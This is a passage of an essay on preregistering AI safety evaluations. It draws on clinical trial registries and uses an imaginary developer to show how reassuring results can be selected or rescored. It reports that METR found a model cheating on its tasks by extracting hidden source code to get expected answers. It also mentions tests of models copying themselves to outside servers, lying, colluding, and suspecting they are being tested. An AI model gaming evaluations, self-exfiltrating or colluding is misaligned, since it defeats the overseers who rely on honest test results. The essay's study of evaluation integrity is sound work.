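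Vaccaro ran every combination of these choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families | 9 |
| Background instructions (act like a human, respond to an incentive, or none) | 3 |
| Distance of the starting number | 3 |
| Way of presenting the starting number | 3 |
| Estimation question | 5 |
| Treatment of outliers (keep or remove) | 2 |

The options combine into 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could reasonably defend. The index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the starting number, to above 1, a stronger effect than is usual in humans. By choosing which versions to report, a researcher could conclude that AI models share the human bias, lack it, or have the opposite one.

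She could even make the finding look robust by reporting that it held in three models from different companies. Readers would conclude from this that the effect was general. But there are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, and readers wouldn't know that she had picked the three that agreed.

Vaccaro offers the simulation only as an illustration and doesn't claim to know whether AI models show anchoring. The range also exaggerates the freedom a single evaluator would have. The nine models may differ, and someone testing only one would have 270 versions to choose from. Some of the spread is presumably random noise, because the highest and lowest of 2,430 estimates would differ even if the true effect never changed. Still, 270 is far more than the 20 outcomes that could make a useless drug look effective.

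### Prompts that nobody can write in advance

Registering exact prompts works well when researchers want to know how a model responds to a particular wording. But safety testers usually want to know the most a model can do. They have to try different prompts and tools on the model to find out, so they can't write down the best prompt before they have access to the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute deals with this by planning the method of elicitation and leaving the details open. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), staff describe how they write, review and approve their experiments before they start work on a new model. They even draft the report of the results. They call this preregistration, and their plans include:

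- the background and the risk that the test is meant to measure
- the tasks, the baselines for comparison, the scoring and the analysis
- a protocol or guidelines for elicitation
- the kinds of headline claims that they expect to make.

The plan does not include the final prompts, tools or settings. This gives testers a lot of freedom, but the institute limits it by using separate tasks for elicitation and for the final test. Otherwise, testers might find a prompt that happened to suit the test questions and overestimate what the model could do on other tasks.

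A developer could register the same kind of commitment by stating which tasks its testers will use to develop prompts, which they will keep for the final test, and how much staff time and computing power they will spend on elicitation. A reader could then check whether the testers made the promised effort. For a test of dangerous capabilities, that check is probably more useful than knowing the exact prompt, because a low score means much less after a day's work than after a month's.

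The institute plans ahead largely because it often tests models just before release, when there is little time to design experiments or check their quality. Carro and colleagues consider PREP-Eval poorly suited to short timelines, but the institute's approach suggests that testers can meet such timelines if they finish the plan before they receive the model.

The institute's plans also have a different purpose from a trial registry. The institute wants its teams to agree on what the report will look like, to reduce the work left for the testing period and to allow time for quality checks. Its stated aims don't include letting outsiders compare the plan with the results, and it doesn't mention filing plans in a public registry. The arrangement it described would help the institute avoid mistakes, but it wouldn't help a reader find a missing test. The institute's practice may have changed since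 2024.

The institute was also developing a staged system, which it called a work in progress. The system would start with automated tests lasting a few days. If these suggested a significant increase in a worrying capability, staff would spend one to two weeks testing it more manually. If that raised further concerns, experts would work on it for several weeks, possibly running studies with human participants. A developer using a system like this could register in advance the scores that would trigger each later stage. Readers could then ask why a report gave no second-stage results when the first-stage score was high enough to require them.

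### Other recommendations and early trials

General advice on testing AI also includes preregistration. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by Paskov and colleagues, organises its suggestions for evaluating general-purpose AI models by stage, from design to documentation. According to Carro and colleagues, it recommends preregistration as a "gold standard" at the design stage. McCaslin and colleagues, whose STREAM standard also covers preregistration, say the checklist by Paskov's group includes registering the analysis and specifying prompting techniques and computing budgets.

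These recommendations are not entirely independent, since Paskov also co-wrote PREP-Eval. They include little practical guidance, which is one reason Carro and colleagues wrote a more detailed protocol.

Machine-learning researchers had already tried a form of preregistration at two workshops attached to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The organisers of the 2020 workshop complained in *The pre-registration experiment* that the field rewards papers that "beat the state of the art". Researchers therefore tend to leave out their failures, and other groups waste time repeating them.

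The workshops reviewed papers before the experiments had results, much like Registered Reports in psychology. Reviewers judged the reasoning behind an idea and the design of the experiment, because they had no scores to compare. The 2021 proposal to NeurIPS described a full review cycle, building on the first workshop and a small 2019 trial in computer vision.

Both workshops published proceedings. The first volume, from the NeurIPS workshop held online on 11 December 2020, opens with papers on analysing three-dimensional scans and choosing which data to label first. The second has a preface by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2022). The workshops showed that some machine-learning researchers would voluntarily submit their plans for review. But academics had much less at stake than a company waiting to release a model, so their willingness is weak evidence of what developers would do.

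### From trial protocol to evaluation plan

The table below matches the main parts of a trial protocol with their closest equivalents in a plan for testing an AI model. The last column shows what a developer might write for the hacking test described earlier.

| Trial protocol | AI evaluation plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Model version and active safeguards | The exact version intended for release, with safeguards off |
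| Number of participants | Number of tasks | 50 practice networks |
| Drug and dose | Elicitation | Standard hacking tools; two weeks of tuning on 20 separate networks |
| Comparison group | Earlier model or human baseline | The previous model with the same tools |
| Primary outcome | Metric and threshold | Share of networks entered; extra safeguards at 40% |
| Stopping rule | Attempt budget | Ten attempts per network, each with the same computing limit |
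| Missing data | Refusals, crashes and garbled answers | One retry; scores reported with refusals counted both ways |
| Analysis plan | Scoring and statistics | Success means reading a marked file; 95% confidence interval |
| Random allocation | No counterpart when testing a model alone | – |
| Consent and health monitoring | No counterpart for the model | – |
| Blinding of participants | No close counterpart | – |
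| No counterpart | Overlap between test and training data | Networks built after training and never published |

The model version in an AI evaluation corresponds only loosely to the participants in a clinical trial. Doctors test a drug on a sample of patients to learn about other patients. AI testers already have the model they want to learn about and sample tasks instead, so the number of tasks determines how precise the result is.

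Because scores vary by chance, the developer needs to state in advance how it will treat a score just below the threshold for adding safeguards. On a test of 60 questions, for example, a model that can answer 80% of all such questions will usually score between 70% and 90%. If the threshold is 80%, the developer might compare it with the score itself, so a model that gets 47 questions right (78%) falls below. Or it might require the whole confidence interval to be below the threshold, so a model falls below only if it gets about 40 or fewer right (67%). Both rules are defensible, but a developer that chooses between them after seeing the score can in effect choose whether to add safeguards.

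A registered plan for a dangerous-capability test would set the number of attempts, so that testers don't give up before the model succeeds. A stopping rule in a drug trial similarly keeps researchers from adding patients until the drug seems to work. If a model breaks into a certain network in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts to interpret a report that the model "did not succeed."

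When testers can give two models exactly the same tasks, they do not need random allocation, which is an advantage over medicine. Human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people do something, do require it. Researchers often assign participants at random to work with or without the model, as in a drug trial, and participants must also consent. PREP-Eval applies less directly to these studies, and Carro and colleagues suggest basing them on established methods from psychology and the social sciences.

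Blinding is harder to reproduce. Patients in many trials don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, so their expectations can't easily influence the result. The nearest equivalent would be to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, but Astra often suspected that the AI Security Institute's scenario was simulated. Testers can't promise that a model won't notice, but they can commit to measuring how often it suspects a test and to reporting the results of those runs separately.

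## Which omissions would a registered plan expose?

A registered plan would expose any test that a developer promised and then left out or scored differently. It would not expose a test that the developer never promised, so a determined company could avoid exposure by keeping that test out of its plan.

### Twelve tests, ten results

Larkfield is an imaginary AI company. Before testing its new model, it registers 12 evaluations, each with a threshold, and promises extra safeguards if the model reaches any threshold. Two months later it publishes a model report with 10 results, all below their thresholds, and concludes that the model needs no extra safeguards.

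Someone who has only the report sees ten reassuring results out of ten and is unlikely to learn from it about any other tests. Carro and colleagues complain that even the largest developers disclose very little about whether they tried benchmarks they didn't report. Anyone who also had the plan could draw up this table.

| Test | Registered plan | Model report | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
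| Eight tests, including virology and chemistry | Eight scoring rules | Eight results under the same rules | Reported as planned |
| Breaking into 50 practice networks | Share of networks entered in at least one of ten attempts | Share of all attempts that succeeded: 18% | Scoring changed, not declared |
| Finding unknown software flaws | Included | No result | Missing, no explanation |
| Lying to users under pressure | Included | No result | Missing, no explanation |
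| Copying itself to an outside server | Included | No result | Missing, no explanation |
| Refusing to write malware | Not included | Refused 97% of requests | Added, not declared |

Larkfield now has eight reassuring results out of 12 registered tests, and readers don't know how the model did on the other four.

The scoring change matters because Larkfield had promised extra safeguards if the score reached 40%. Its testers made ten attempts on each of the 50 networks, and 90 of the 500 attempts succeeded, which gives the 18% in the report. But at least one attempt succeeded on 22 of the networks, so the score under the registered rule is 44%. Both figures are accurate. The checker can't calculate the 44% from the report, but the table shows readers that they need to ask for it.

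The plan reveals less about why results are missing. Suppose a server failure ruined the test for software flaws, the testers ran out of time for the test of lying, and the model copied itself in a third of its attempts. The table shows the same gap for all three tests, so a reader can't tell which missing result was bad. Still, Larkfield now has to explain why these three results are missing. If it blames the server for all of them, it is telling a specific lie that its own staff could contradict.

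The malware result may be sound, but Larkfield might have tried five such tests and published the best. A rule that only registered tests may support a safety claim would guard against this. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) sets a similar rule for medicine. Authorities deciding whether to authorise a new trial must disregard data from other trials unless those trials were registered before they began, with some leeway for older ones. For AI, the rule should apply only to reassuring results. If a tester finds out by accident that a model can break into a power station, that finding should count even though the test wasn't in the plan.

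### How strict should the checker be?

The *COMPare* team accepted any declared change without judging the reasons for it. That standard would be too lenient for Larkfield, which could pass by mentioning its new scoring rule in a footnote. A checker would also need to ask for the score under the original rule.

The categories that Holst and colleagues used for German trials would also be too lenient. They treated a change in how measurements were combined as minor, and did not count a change in how missing data were handled. By those standards, Larkfield's new scoring rule would be a minor change, although it moved the model across a threshold. A new way of treating refusals would not count as a change, although it can decide whether a model crosses a threshold, as it did on OpenAI's laboratory test.

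Checkers make mistakes too, so they should publish their working. The COMPare team posted its coding sheet for every trial so authors and editors could dispute any entry. The team knows of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it recorded. In both cases, it had marked an outcome as missing when the paper reported it in different words.

That checking took hours per trial, but software could now do much of it. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare the original registry entries of 150 trials with the latest versions. The software found 195 of the 203 outcomes that had disappeared and 422 of the 431 that researchers had added. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model, though people took about 27 minutes per trial to check its answers. A long report on an AI model would be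 harder to process than a registry entry, which has labelled fields for each outcome, but a registry could require developers to file results in such fields too.

### Tests that the table would miss

Larkfield could also mislead readers with one of the eight results in the "reported as planned" row. Suppose Larkfield planned two weeks of elicitation work for the virology test. If the report shows that the testers spent one afternoon, the checker can mark a deviation. If the report omits the time spent, the checker should write "cannot tell" rather than "as planned". If Larkfield planned only an afternoon and followed that plan, the low score still means little, but readers can at least see how little effort the company planned and object before the testing starts.

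Registration would also let readers see early when a developer drops a test it ran on its previous model. Suppose Larkfield's last plan included a test of whether copies of the model conspire with each other, and its new plan does not. Anyone who compares the two plans can ask about the omission before the new model has a score. Without a registry, readers would notice it only when the report came out, probably after the company had released the model.

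A registered plan would not expose the omission of a test that has never appeared in any plan. If Larkfield has never checked whether its models can talk employees into weakening security, neither the plan nor the report will mention that test, and the table will have no row for it. To find this gap, a checker would need an agreed list of expected tests. For each item, the developer would either register a test or explain why it wasn't running one.

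US law already requires drug trial sponsors covered by the reporting rules to report deaths from any cause and serious adverse events, even if they never chose either as an outcome. But Congress knew that drugs could kill people when it wrote the law. A list of AI tests can cover only the dangers that someone has thought of, and it could go out of date quickly. OpenAI's tests did not cover unwanted communication between agents in the same coding session when its staff noticed it, and an outside committee would probably have learned of the problem later than they did.

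### Testing first and registering later

Suppose Larkfield goes beyond the carelessness and mild evasion described so far. It runs 20 tests in private, and the model reaches the threshold on six. Larkfield then registers 12 of the other 14, reruns them and reports them all as planned. The checker's table shows 12 out of 12 tests reported as planned, a better record than an honest company would have if one of its tests broke.

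In *How to Crack Pre-registration*, Yamada (2018) uses "PARKing" to mean preregistering a study after the results are known. A researcher who has already finished a study can copy its introduction and methods into a registration form. This only slightly extends ordinary practice, so it appeals to people who would never invent data. Yamada adds that journals cannot detect it, since anyone can forge the dates on data files.

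A registry can prove when Larkfield filed its plan, but not when it ran its tests. Trial registries have the same weakness, because researchers report the start dates of their own trials. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* (Holst and Carlisle, 2024) examined 11,908 trials registered in 2015. In 235 of them (2%), the original entry showed that the trial had started before registration, but researchers later changed the start date so that the trial appeared to have started afterwards. They made 158 of these changes after the trial was over. Of the 235 trials, 113 had a published paper. None of these papers mentioned that the start date had changed, and in 12 of them the researchers explicitly claimed to have registered in advance.

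Holst and Carlisle found no proof that anyone did this on purpose, and some of the edits may have corrected honest mistakes. They could find the edits because the World Health Organization requires registries to keep a public record of every change. That record would not have revealed a false date entered at the start.

Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie in the written declarations her template requires, but argues that the declarations make lying riskier. This seems right for a company, where dozens of employees might know about the 20 private tests. But *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* warns that people will fake registration if it becomes a goal in itself. A rule that only registered tests count would make any plan, including a fake one, more valuable to Larkfield.

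Yamada's own remedy is to have independent laboratories repeat the work. In psychology this would expose many false findings, because a lucky result tends to vanish when someone else repeats the experiment. It would do much less to expose Larkfield, because the model really does score below the threshold on most of those 12 tests, and outsiders who repeated them would get similar results. To find the other six, they would have to choose the tests themselves.

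### A plan that fits any result

If Larkfield instead registered the plan "We will assess hacking ability with suitable benchmarks and report significant findings," anything it reported would match the plan.

Trial registries try to prevent this with required fields. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* lists six elements of a complete definition: the general area, the specific measurement, how researchers will express it (such as change since the start), any cutoff, whether they will treat it as a number or a category, and the time point. Larkfield's definition would have to specify the 50 networks, the ten attempts, what counts as breaking in, whether partial success earns credit, and which version of the model it will test.

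Registry fields don't help much if researchers fill them in badly. ClinicalTrials.gov tells researchers not to enter only a broad area such as "pain", and its staff review the entries. Yet Ying and colleagues found that only 12.8% of 538 outcomes were completely defined when first registered, compared with 74.5% in the latest versions. Researchers therefore added most of the missing detail later, when they may already have seen their data.

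A registry could refuse vague plans until the developer completes them. The software that Ying and colleagues tested caught 91% of the incomplete definitions, and 98% of the definitions it flagged were incomplete. It might do worse on AI plans, since testers have no equally settled way of defining an outcome. It also doesn't check whether a test is any good, so Larkfield could fill in every field for a set of easy questions unrelated to real attacks.

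### One bad result among 120

A company can also hide a result by publishing it among many others. Suppose Larkfield registers 120 tests and reports all of them as planned. The model reaches the threshold on the self-copying test, and that result appears on page 214 of the report. Larkfield can also claim that the result is probably a fluke, because if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 120 tests of a harmless model will produce about six false alarms on average.

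Drug regulators deal with this problem by making companies rank their outcomes in advance. According to FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the primary outcomes are the basis for concluding that a study has met its objectives. Exploratory outcomes rank lowest and "are generally not used to support conclusions," according to a passage of the guidance quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Larkfield could likewise name one or two deciding tests for each danger and set a rule for what happens if the model reaches the threshold on one of them. It would then have to report those results first, and it couldn't dismiss a bad result as one of 120.

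A developer that ranks its tests can still choose the wrong one as primary. If Larkfield expects a bad result on the copying test, it can rank that test as exploratory and make an easier one primary. In medicine, the FDA can reject a trial whose primary outcome doesn't matter to patients, and Larkfield would need a similar reviewer.

Yamada describes a related trick called overissuing, in which researchers register many nearly identical experiments and report only those that succeed. Larkfield could file ten plans for the same hacking test with slightly different settings, then cite only the one with the lowest score. Yamada thinks reviewers would struggle to notice this because they don't know what else a researcher has registered. An AI registry could largely solve the problem by keeping all the plans for a model in one public record, where readers could easily see that nine of them had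 no results.

### Changing the plan after the results

In the original example, Larkfield changed its scoring rule in the report. It could instead have waited until it saw the 44%, amended the registered rule to the share of all attempts, and then published the 18%. The report would then have matched the current plan.

Some researchers change trial plans at a similarly late stage. Holst and colleagues found that the registered primary outcome changed between the end of the trial and publication in 159 of the 1,746 German trials (9%). The change was major in 49 of them. Researchers may have been updating neglected registry entries, but by then they could also have known the results.

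The safeguard is to date every amendment and keep the old version. This exposes Larkfield's change only if someone reads the old version, which is tedious on ClinicalTrials.gov. Holst and Carlisle point out that the front page of an entry doesn't show whether researchers have moved the start date, and one trial in their sample had 180 versions. A registry for AI could show the original and current rules side by side, and require the developer to state whether anyone had seen results before the change.

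Even then, the date of an amendment doesn't show what the testers knew. An engineer can see scores from an AI test within minutes, long before the company considers the test complete. Larkfield could truthfully say that it amended the plan before the final analysis. A checker would need the test logs to find out whether the engineer had already seen 22 networks compromised.

### Eleven hours or 270?

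One case shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The evaluation used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

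METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
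|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all three estimates and said it considered none robust. It explained that discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR did not give the rate of cheating, so readers can't tell how many attempts the choice affected.

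If METR had registered its standard rule beforehand, readers would have known that 11.3 hours was the main result. METR had little reason to favour one figure over another, but a developer scoring its own model might have one. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is about level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A company that wanted to look safe would prefer the lower figure, and one that wanted to impress customers might prefer the higher.

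Setting the scoring rule in advance would not have settled how capable the model is. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although skill at finding loopholes is also worrying. The interval under the standard rule is very wide, and the result depends on how much of the cheating METR caught. METR also says that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a plan would need to specify that wording too.

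A more useful plan would have specified what METR would do if cheating turned out to be common. For example, if the model cheated in more than 10% of attempts, the plan might have required METR to publish the estimate under every rule, report the cheating rate separately, and draw no conclusion from the time horizon alone. METR did roughly this anyway, except that it didn't publish the rate. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. If a plan had required only the standard figure, METR could have published 11.3 hours and nothing else, and a checker would have found no discrepancy.

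## Can a plan bind when tests are cheap and the model keeps changing?

A registered plan binds a drug company because the company files it before anyone can know the result. When the remdesivir trial appeared on the public registry, its investigators had no patient data, and enrolling everyone took about two months. They could not have run the trial privately, looked at the outcome and then registered whichever version had worked. The drug also stayed the same, so doctors later prescribed what the trial had tested.

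Unlike clinical trials, many AI tests let a developer put a set of questions to a model it already has, read the scores within minutes, change the prompt and try again. The developer may also train the model further after testing, so the version it releases is not the one it tested.

### A dollar and 30 seconds

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023), an economist at MIT, argued against registering experiments on language models because they are so cheap and quick to run. He repeated well-known economics experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 in place of human subjects. In one, the model judged whether a hardware store could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. All his experiments together cost about $50. He argued that a registry works for ordinary experiments because each one has a fixed cost, which limits how many a researcher can run. For an experiment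 that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, he wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." He preferred that researchers publish code that anyone can easily rerun to see whether small changes in wording alter the result.

Running all 2,430 versions of Vaccaro's anchoring experiment one after another would cost $2,430 at Horton's prices and take about 20 hours. The 270 versions for a single model would take a little over two hours, so a researcher could run them all first and then file a plan for the best one.

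Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that because cost no longer limits how many versions researchers try, something else must. She compares AI experiments with meta-analyses, which combine the results of existing studies. Researchers can redo a meta-analysis almost for free, choosing different studies until they like the answer, yet PROSPERO, a registry for such reviews, has wide support. She also argues that published code reproduces only the version researchers chose to publish. Reviewers with deadlines would have to look for the alternatives, even though the researchers already know which ones they tried.

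One of Horton's own experiments shows why that matters. GPT-3 chose between an experienced and an inexperienced applicant for a dishwashing job, with and without a minimum wage. Horton told the model that the typical wage was $12 an hour, and reported that without this hint it gave too much weight to experience. Horton, Filippas and Manning, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, revised in February 2026), add that the minimum wage had a larger effect when the prompt included the hint. The hint was reasonable, and they disclosed its effect. If they had not, anyone who reran the code would have got the same result without learning how much it depended on one sentence.

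In the revised paper, Horton and his co-authors accept that researchers can easily "prompt hack", or try prompts until one gives the result they want. They recommend public code and many variations of each prompt. For the shovel question, they translated the prompt into ten languages, then had an AI model write ten versions about other goods or events and ten more designed to change the answer. Because each run costs little, a researcher can run every variation, but she still chooses which ones to run and which to report. Vaccaro suggests that researchers who register the whole set also fix a rule for combining the results, such as taking the worst case. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the worst case would be the highest score.

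Vaccaro is right that cheap tests need some constraint, but her reply does not resolve Horton's doubt about whether registration can provide it. Filing a plan restrains researchers only if they have to file it before they start searching for a result. Vaccaro's template asks them to disclose their earlier attempts, which depends on their honesty. The comparison with PROSPERO shows that people support registering cheap research, but Vaccaro offers no evidence that registration has made meta-analyses more reliable.

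Horton's alternative has its own weaknesses when the subject is a particular AI model. Outsiders often can't obtain a developer's most sensitive tests, or a copy of the model without safeguards, so they can't rerun the evaluations that depend on them. Developers also retire models. By 2026 OpenAI had retired the GPT-3 models used in the original paper, and Horton and his co-authors had to redo the experiments on newer ones. Horton had foreseen this and pointed out that nobody can bring back the same human subjects either. That is a fair answer for research about people in general, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to check a claim about one model.

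Horton's argument also applies only to cheap tests. Nobody can easily repeat a human uplift study, or several weeks of expert testing, until they get the result they want. By his reasoning, a registry should therefore suit such work fairly well, though automated tests are harder to handle.

### Waiting for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, found something that a researcher still cannot test when she files her plan: a model that nobody has released. ("P-hacking" means adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result.)

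Under the protocol proposed by Thomas and colleagues, a researcher first tries out prompts and settings on existing models as much as she likes. She then registers the exact procedure and a rule for which future models qualify. When the first qualifying model comes out, she runs the registered analysis on it, and that result is the one that counts. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, because otherwise she could exclude a model with an awkward result. She may set conditions on price or minimum performance, and she says in advance what she will do if the model's answers are unusable. One Google model gave no usable set of answers in any version of the two tasks that Thomas and colleagues used to test the protocol.

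They chose tasks where they knew the right answer, so that they could recognise a false result.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did a person or an AI write this review? | On which of two consecutive days did this person eat fewer calories? |
| Material | 100 scientific reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available | 100 pairs of days from a diet-tracking app, with no treatment in between |
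| Truth | People wrote all of them | The second day was lower about half the time |
| Counted as a manipulated result | At least 3% labelled "AI" | "Second day" in at least 53% of answers |
| Manipulated results | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations used leading prompts, such as one that described the diet treatment as promising. Others changed how random the model's answers were, or asked ten questions at once. Whenever a configuration produced a false result on one model, they checked whether it did the same on the next model released.

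About three quarters of the manipulated results did not carry over. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of them when the researcher tried to game it by registering the configuration that had given the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often in the past. With models from only one company, it blocked at least half, though these figures are based on small numbers.

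To check whether the safeguard also blocked true findings, the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. Measuring with the next model detected these effects about as often as measuring a second time with the same model.

Chance accounts for some of the apparent success. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose this low threshold to catch small shifts. They say a conventional test would require 59%, and only two of the 44 manipulated results in their table reached that. Many of the others may have been lucky scores that would not have recurred on a second attempt.

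The same table also shows how far the protocol keeps a researcher from benefiting from searches on old models. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) gave a false result. A configuration that had given a false result on one model did so on the next in 27% of cases. Searching on old models therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage on the new one, which is the protocol's aim. For the peer reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, so a configuration that had given a false result once was about twice as likely as usual to give another. The protocol can't do much about the false results that a poor measuring tool produces without any searching.

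Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had produced false results on the previous model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and six of those seven produced none on Grok 4.20. With only seven configurations, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 49% to 97%. Their one deviation, declared in a footnote, was to include GPT 5.4, which had come out shortly before they registered and was not on the plan's list of earlier models. Including it did not make the protocol look better, because with GPT 5.3 Chat, the model before it, the count would have been five out of five.

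Using a newer model would not let the researcher safely skip registration. Four of the six models released after the plan still gave a false result under at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher with no plan could try many more than 11. A researcher who does register could still file dozens of plans and reveal only the one that worked. Registration sites have some defences against this. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes every plan public after a delay.

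The protocol's main drawback is that researchers must wait for a new model. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average (median 10.3), less time than most drug trials need just to recruit patients.

### A developer already has the next model

The protocol works because the researcher can't access the next model before its release. The company that builds the model, here an imaginary developer called Larkfield, does have early access and also chooses the release date. Larkfield could privately test 1,000 configurations, register the one with the most reassuring result, and release the model a week later as the first that qualifies. The public dates would still be in the right order, so checking them wouldn't reveal the private tests.

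Larkfield's model report has to establish whether one particular model is safe to release. Larkfield could register a test of another company's next model, whose results it couldn't yet know, but those results wouldn't show whether the model in its report is safe. A researcher who uses AI to compare food diaries can switch to any competent model because the research is about what people eat.

Developers also face a drawback if prompts that worked on one model often fail on the next, because a prompt registered for a hacking test may draw out less than the new model can do. Thomas and colleagues found no loss of true effects, but they checked this only on the diaries, where the model makes a simple judgement. This risk of underestimating the model is another reason to register the elicitation method and leave the final prompt open.

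Even when outside testers receive a model before the public does, they can benefit more from the protocol than the developer can. If the UK's AI Security Institute filed its advance plans with a registry, readers could see that its testers chose their methods before they had access to the model. The developer might already have run similar tests, but it would not have chosen which ones the institute registered.

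### Three models in four weeks

In September 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 within four weeks. Faster releases make the next-model protocol easier for outside researchers, because they don't wait as long for a new model. But developers have less time to plan, test and report on each model before the next one is due. Any rule meant to put developers in a position closer to a drug company's has to work at that pace.

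Developers could be required to register their test plans before they test any copy of the model saved during the final training run, perhaps at the start of the run. The finished model would not exist yet, just as a trial's data don't exist when the investigators register it. A deadline at the end of the run would be too late, because developers can test the saved copies during training. A copy from the last week is probably much more like the finished model than Grok 4.20 is like GPT 5.4, so the developer would learn from its scores which tests to leave out. Neither Vaccaro nor Thomas and colleagues propose such a deadline, and no experiment has tested how well it would work.

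With three models in four weeks, Anthropic would probably have had to file plans for all three before it had published results for any of them. A standing plan that covered every new model would save much of that work. But once the company had tested Fable 5.1, it would have a good idea which tests Opus 5.5 might do badly on, and it could amend the plan to remove them. A registry could let developers add tests at any time but remove them only for models they have not begun to train.

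A second remedy is to separate the tests used during development from the final ones, as the AI Security Institute does. Vaccaro notes that machine-learning researchers have long held back some test questions to avoid tuning their models to them. A developer could seal a set of tasks and run it once, on the version it intends to release. If an outside body kept the sealed tasks, the developer couldn't rehearse on them, regardless of when it wrote its plan. This suits tests with many interchangeable tasks, such as Larkfield's 50 practice networks. It is harder for a behavioural test built around a single scenario, because there may be nothing comparable to hold back.

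A set of sealed tasks also works for only one model, because once the developer has seen the results, it can prepare the next model for those tasks. Three models therefore need three sets. If Larkfield divided its 50 networks among three models, each would face about 17. For a score near 40%, the margin of error would grow from about 14 percentage points to 23, which is too wide to judge reliably whether a model has crossed a 40% threshold. Larkfield could build another 100 networks. That would be expensive, but it would restore some of the fixed cost that Horton thought a registry needs.

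A cryptographic fingerprint would show whether the developer had released the model it tested. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same string. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the file's contents, so a company can publish one for a secret model. Vaccaro asks researchers to record a model's fingerprint when they test one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, and to note any compression they used. For a private model, an auditor with access would have to confirm that the company was running the version with the published fingerprint, because customers see only its answers.

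A developer who files the plan before training ends can't include the fingerprint in it. A registry would therefore need to accept the plan first and the fingerprint just before the final tests begin.

Fingerprints would be easy to produce even at September's pace, but they would miss some important differences. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have different safeguards and would respond differently to a dangerous request, yet their weights may well have the same fingerprint. The registry entry should therefore also identify the safeguards, standing instructions and tools. Vaccaro also recommends archiving every input and output in case the provider later alters the model.

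The developer needs a rule for what to do if the fingerprints of the tested and released versions differ. Adaptive trials offer a model, because investigators may change the design in response to early results, but only in ways they have set out beforehand. Vaccaro's template allows the same for AI experiments. For example, a developer could register that after any further training following the final hacking test, it will repeat the test on new networks.

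The rule must also specify which score counts. Suppose Larkfield's model can really break into 44% of networks like these, above the 40% threshold at which it promised extra safeguards. A single test on 50 networks has about a 24% chance of giving a score below 40%. If Larkfield makes two minor updates and tests again after each, it has a 56% chance of getting at least one score below the threshold, which it could then report. Using the highest score would prevent this but would cause false alarms. A model that can really break into 36% of networks would reach the threshold at least once in three tests about 70% of the time. If the updates are small, combining all 150 results from the three tests is probably the best rule, provided Larkfield commits to it before the first test.

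At some point an update becomes a new model that needs its own full set of tests, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to delay calling it one for as long as possible. The developer may also want to rely on tests of an earlier model, as Anthropic did when it based its judgement of Claude Opus 5 partly on its assessment of Claude Fable 5. A registered rule could allow this only when the new model scores lower than the old one on a short list of named tests. Without such a rule, the developer would decide whether the old tests were good enough after seeing the new model's scores, possibly a few days before the planned release.

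## What does preregistration achieve when the developer wants the test to find nothing?

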